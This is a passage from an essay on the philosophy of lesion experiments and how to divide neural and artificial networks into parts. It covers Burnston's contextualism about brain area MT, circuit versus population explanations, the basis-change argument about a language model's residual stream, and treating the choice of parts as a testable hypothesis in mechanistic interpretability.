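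*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on mice by Li and colleagues (2016) that supports this reply. While a mouse waits to make a movement, activity on both sides of the front of its cortex predicts which movement it will make. Briefly silencing one side disrupted that side's activity, but it quickly recovered. When the experimenters silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. The recovery is a fact about dynamics, but the lesions show which parts produce it. Either side can maintain the plan, and an undisturbed side can restore the other.

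The case for explanation without parts is stronger when the question is about what many systems have in common. Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, gives the example of neurons that differ greatly in their molecular details but respond to input current in the same way. The explanation is a mathematical demonstration that all the neurons in one such class can be transformed into a single abstract model. A list of one neuron's ion channels would not explain the shared response, because the channels differ between neurons. Bullinaria's explanation of why regular words survive damage better than exceptions is similar, because it depends on how far the total inputs are from a threshold, not on which units supply them. But explaining why one particular lesion stopped one particular network requires more detail.

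Lesions can test the claim that only some global quantity matters. If the claim is true, two lesions that change the quantity by the same amount should do the same harm. Lashley made such a claim about the amount of cortex removed. Thomas's reanalysis gave some evidence against it, because the site of the lesion also seemed to matter.

### Circuits or population states?

Neuroscientists also disagree about whether to explain a behaviour by individual neurons and their connections or by the states of a whole population. The circuit approach is sometimes called Sherringtonian, after Charles Sherrington's work on reflexes, and the population approach Hopfieldian, after John Hopfield's network models of memory. In a population of 100 neurons, the 100 activities at any moment define a point in a space with 100 dimensions. On the population view, a computation is a movement of this point or a transformation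 from one such space to another. The wiring then explains only why the population has the states it does, whereas on the circuit view it explains the behaviour directly.

One argument for the population view is that the point representing the population's activity follows much the same path whichever neurons an experimenter samples, so the particular neurons seem not to matter. Hu and colleagues cite a study of the prefrontal cortex in which experimenters could still recover information about a task from the population after excluding every neuron that was individually selective for it.

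Another argument is that neurons that respond to combinations of signals make new computations possible. Suppose one neuron signals A and another signals B, each with a 1 or a 0. No weighted sum of the two with a single threshold can compute exclusive-or. If a third neuron is active only when both A and B are, its activity is AB, and the sum

A + B − 2AB

is 1 when exactly one signal is on and 0 otherwise. The third neuron has given the population an extra dimension. In a network this small, a circuit diagram explains the result just as well, and losing the third neuron makes the answer wrong when both signals are on. The population view has more to offer when hundreds of neurons each respond to a different combination and the network can do without any one of them.

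Defenders of circuits can reply that a population has its states only because of its connections. They can also point out that a brain may not use everything an experimenter can read from it. According to Hu and colleagues, experimenters can decode a picture's category from signals across much of the human visual system, but only some of these signals predict how people categorise the picture.

In an artificial network, algebra can settle part of the dispute. Suppose weights U turn an input x into activity h = Ux, and the next layer reads h through weights W. Now replace U with QU and W with WQ⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix. The next layer receives

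WQ⁻¹QUx = WUx,

exactly as before. The activity of every unit may have changed, and so may every connection, but the network computes the same function. Lesions of single units can now give different results, while lesions of the corresponding directions give the same ones. A layer like this has no reason to be divided into its units, and the residual stream of a language model is roughly such a layer. The exchange generally fails if each unit applies its own nonlinear function to its input, so in those layers the units have a better claim to be the parts.

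This example counts against a purely circuit-based explanation of such a layer, because the wiring can change completely without affecting the computation. It would count against the population view if two lesions left the population following the same path but affected behaviour differently, because behaviour would then depend on something about the neurons or connections that the path leaves out.

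### Parts whose functions change

Burnston thinks that opponents of decomposition have chosen too easy a target. He reconstructs their reasoning as follows:

1. If a system is decomposable, one can specify what each part does with little reference to the rest of the system.
2. In complex systems, what a part does depends on its context, its interactions and the structure of the network.
3. Therefore, complex systems are not decomposable.

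Burnston rejects the first premise, which he calls atomism, but accepts the second. He defends contextualism, the view that the brain is decomposable if we can say what each part does in a given context, and if the functions of different areas vary across contexts in different ways.

His main example is MT, an area of the visual cortex that textbooks describe as processing motion. In one study, 94% of its cells were selective for both motion and depth. Their responses to depth predict animals' judgements of depth, and stimulating the cells can change those judgements. MT doesn't divide into a motion part and a depth part, because the same cells serve both functions.

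Burnston suggests that background rhythms in the brain help the same cells do different jobs. For example, a group of cells might fire equally often for light and dark stimuli, but at the peak of a slow rhythm for dark and at the trough for light. Another region could then distinguish the two by timing.

If Burnston is right, a lesion shows a part's role only in the context of the test. An experimenter who lesioned MT and tested animals only on motion would miss its role in judging depth. The context can also be the state of the rest of the network. In GPT-2-small, the effect of lesioning one backup head reversed once the name mover heads had been removed.

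Contextualism could explain away any unexpected result as a change of context. Burnston responds by looking for changes that do *not* alter a part's function. For example, MT represents depth in both moving and stationary objects, so what researchers learn about depth from one should help them predict the other. If every new stimulus needed its own description, a contextual account would be little more than a list of results. Equal damage from every lesion within one context would be weaker evidence against Burnston, because losing any step in a chain can stop the whole process even if each step does something different.

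### Explaining a network by its training

Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording, who co-wrote the microprocessor study with Jonas, propose looking for understanding somewhere else entirely. Their argument, which Thompson discusses, goes roughly like this:

1. People can understand a system only through a description compact enough for them to take in, such as a textbook.
2. There may be no compact description of what the millions of weights in a trained network do.
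3. The network's architecture, its objective (what training rewards) and its learning rule can fit into fewer than 100 lines of code.
4. Therefore, we may understand the network better through these than through its weights.

Thompson replies that what people find intelligible changes as they develop new concepts and tools, so an explanation that is baffling now may later make sense. The true explanation may also be complicated, and if aliens sent it to us, it would still be true even if no human could follow it. She treats intelligibility as one constraint on the search for explanations, not as its main goal.

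Another possible reply draws on a distinction that Thompson takes from the philosopher Wesley Salmon. One can explain the destruction of Hiroshima by describing how an aircraft carried and dropped the bomb, or by describing how a nuclear chain reaction works. Similarly, training explains how a network came to be as it is, but researchers usually lesion a network to find out how it works now. Knowing the training program may not be enough to determine that. Watson's two designs for exclusive-or compute the same function on the training examples but respond differently to lesions, and the same program might produce either one, depending on the random starting weights.

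Still, training does explain some lesion results. Guest and colleagues traced the difference between naming animals and naming artefacts to the statistics of the training items, and Morcos and colleagues found that networks trained on shuffled labels were more fragile. One could test such explanations by training many networks with the same program but different starting weights, then lesioning them all. If the pattern of damage differed greatly between networks, the program alone could not explain it. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the answer may depend on the level of description, because a circuit's algorithm can remain fairly consistent across training and model sizes while the components that carry it out change.

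Lesions can also provide evidence that a particular function has a compact description. For example, Pythia 1B depends on five heads for the Greater-Than task. Finding these heads makes it more likely that a short explanation exists, though it does not explain how the model compares numbers.

### Treating the choice of parts as a hypothesis

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that there need not be one true way to divide a network. They point out that mechanisms are nested. A neuron's firing can be a single step in one mechanism, and is itself explained by ion channels opening and closing. Neither level is more real, and which is more useful depends on the purpose, such as controlling a model's outputs or detecting deception. Williams and colleagues therefore judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction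 and intervention.

Some decompositions are still better than others. For the network that needs "(a and b) or (c and d)", grouping the units as {a, b} and {c, d} explains why it can lose a and b but not a and d, while grouping them as {a, c} and {b, d} does not. A single decomposition of a network that gave the best predictions at every level and for every purpose would be evidence against Williams and colleagues' pluralism.

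Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of part as a hypothesis and testing it against the alternatives. A researcher who finds a selective unit should check whether the rest of the population can perform the computation without it, and a researcher who finds a pattern across a population should check whether a few units are enough to produce it.

Showing that a part affects a behaviour does not establish what the part does. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts singing immediately, but after a permanent lesion of the same region the song recovers. The sudden loss disturbs downstream circuits, so its immediate effect does not reliably show what the region itself does.

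Hu and colleagues suggest testing a claim about a part's role by stating the operation it is supposed to perform and working out what else should follow. For example, if an attention head copies the name it attends to, redirecting its attention from "Mary" to "John" should make it raise the score for "John" instead. A lesion that only made the model worse at choosing between the names would not distinguish copying from many other roles the head might have.
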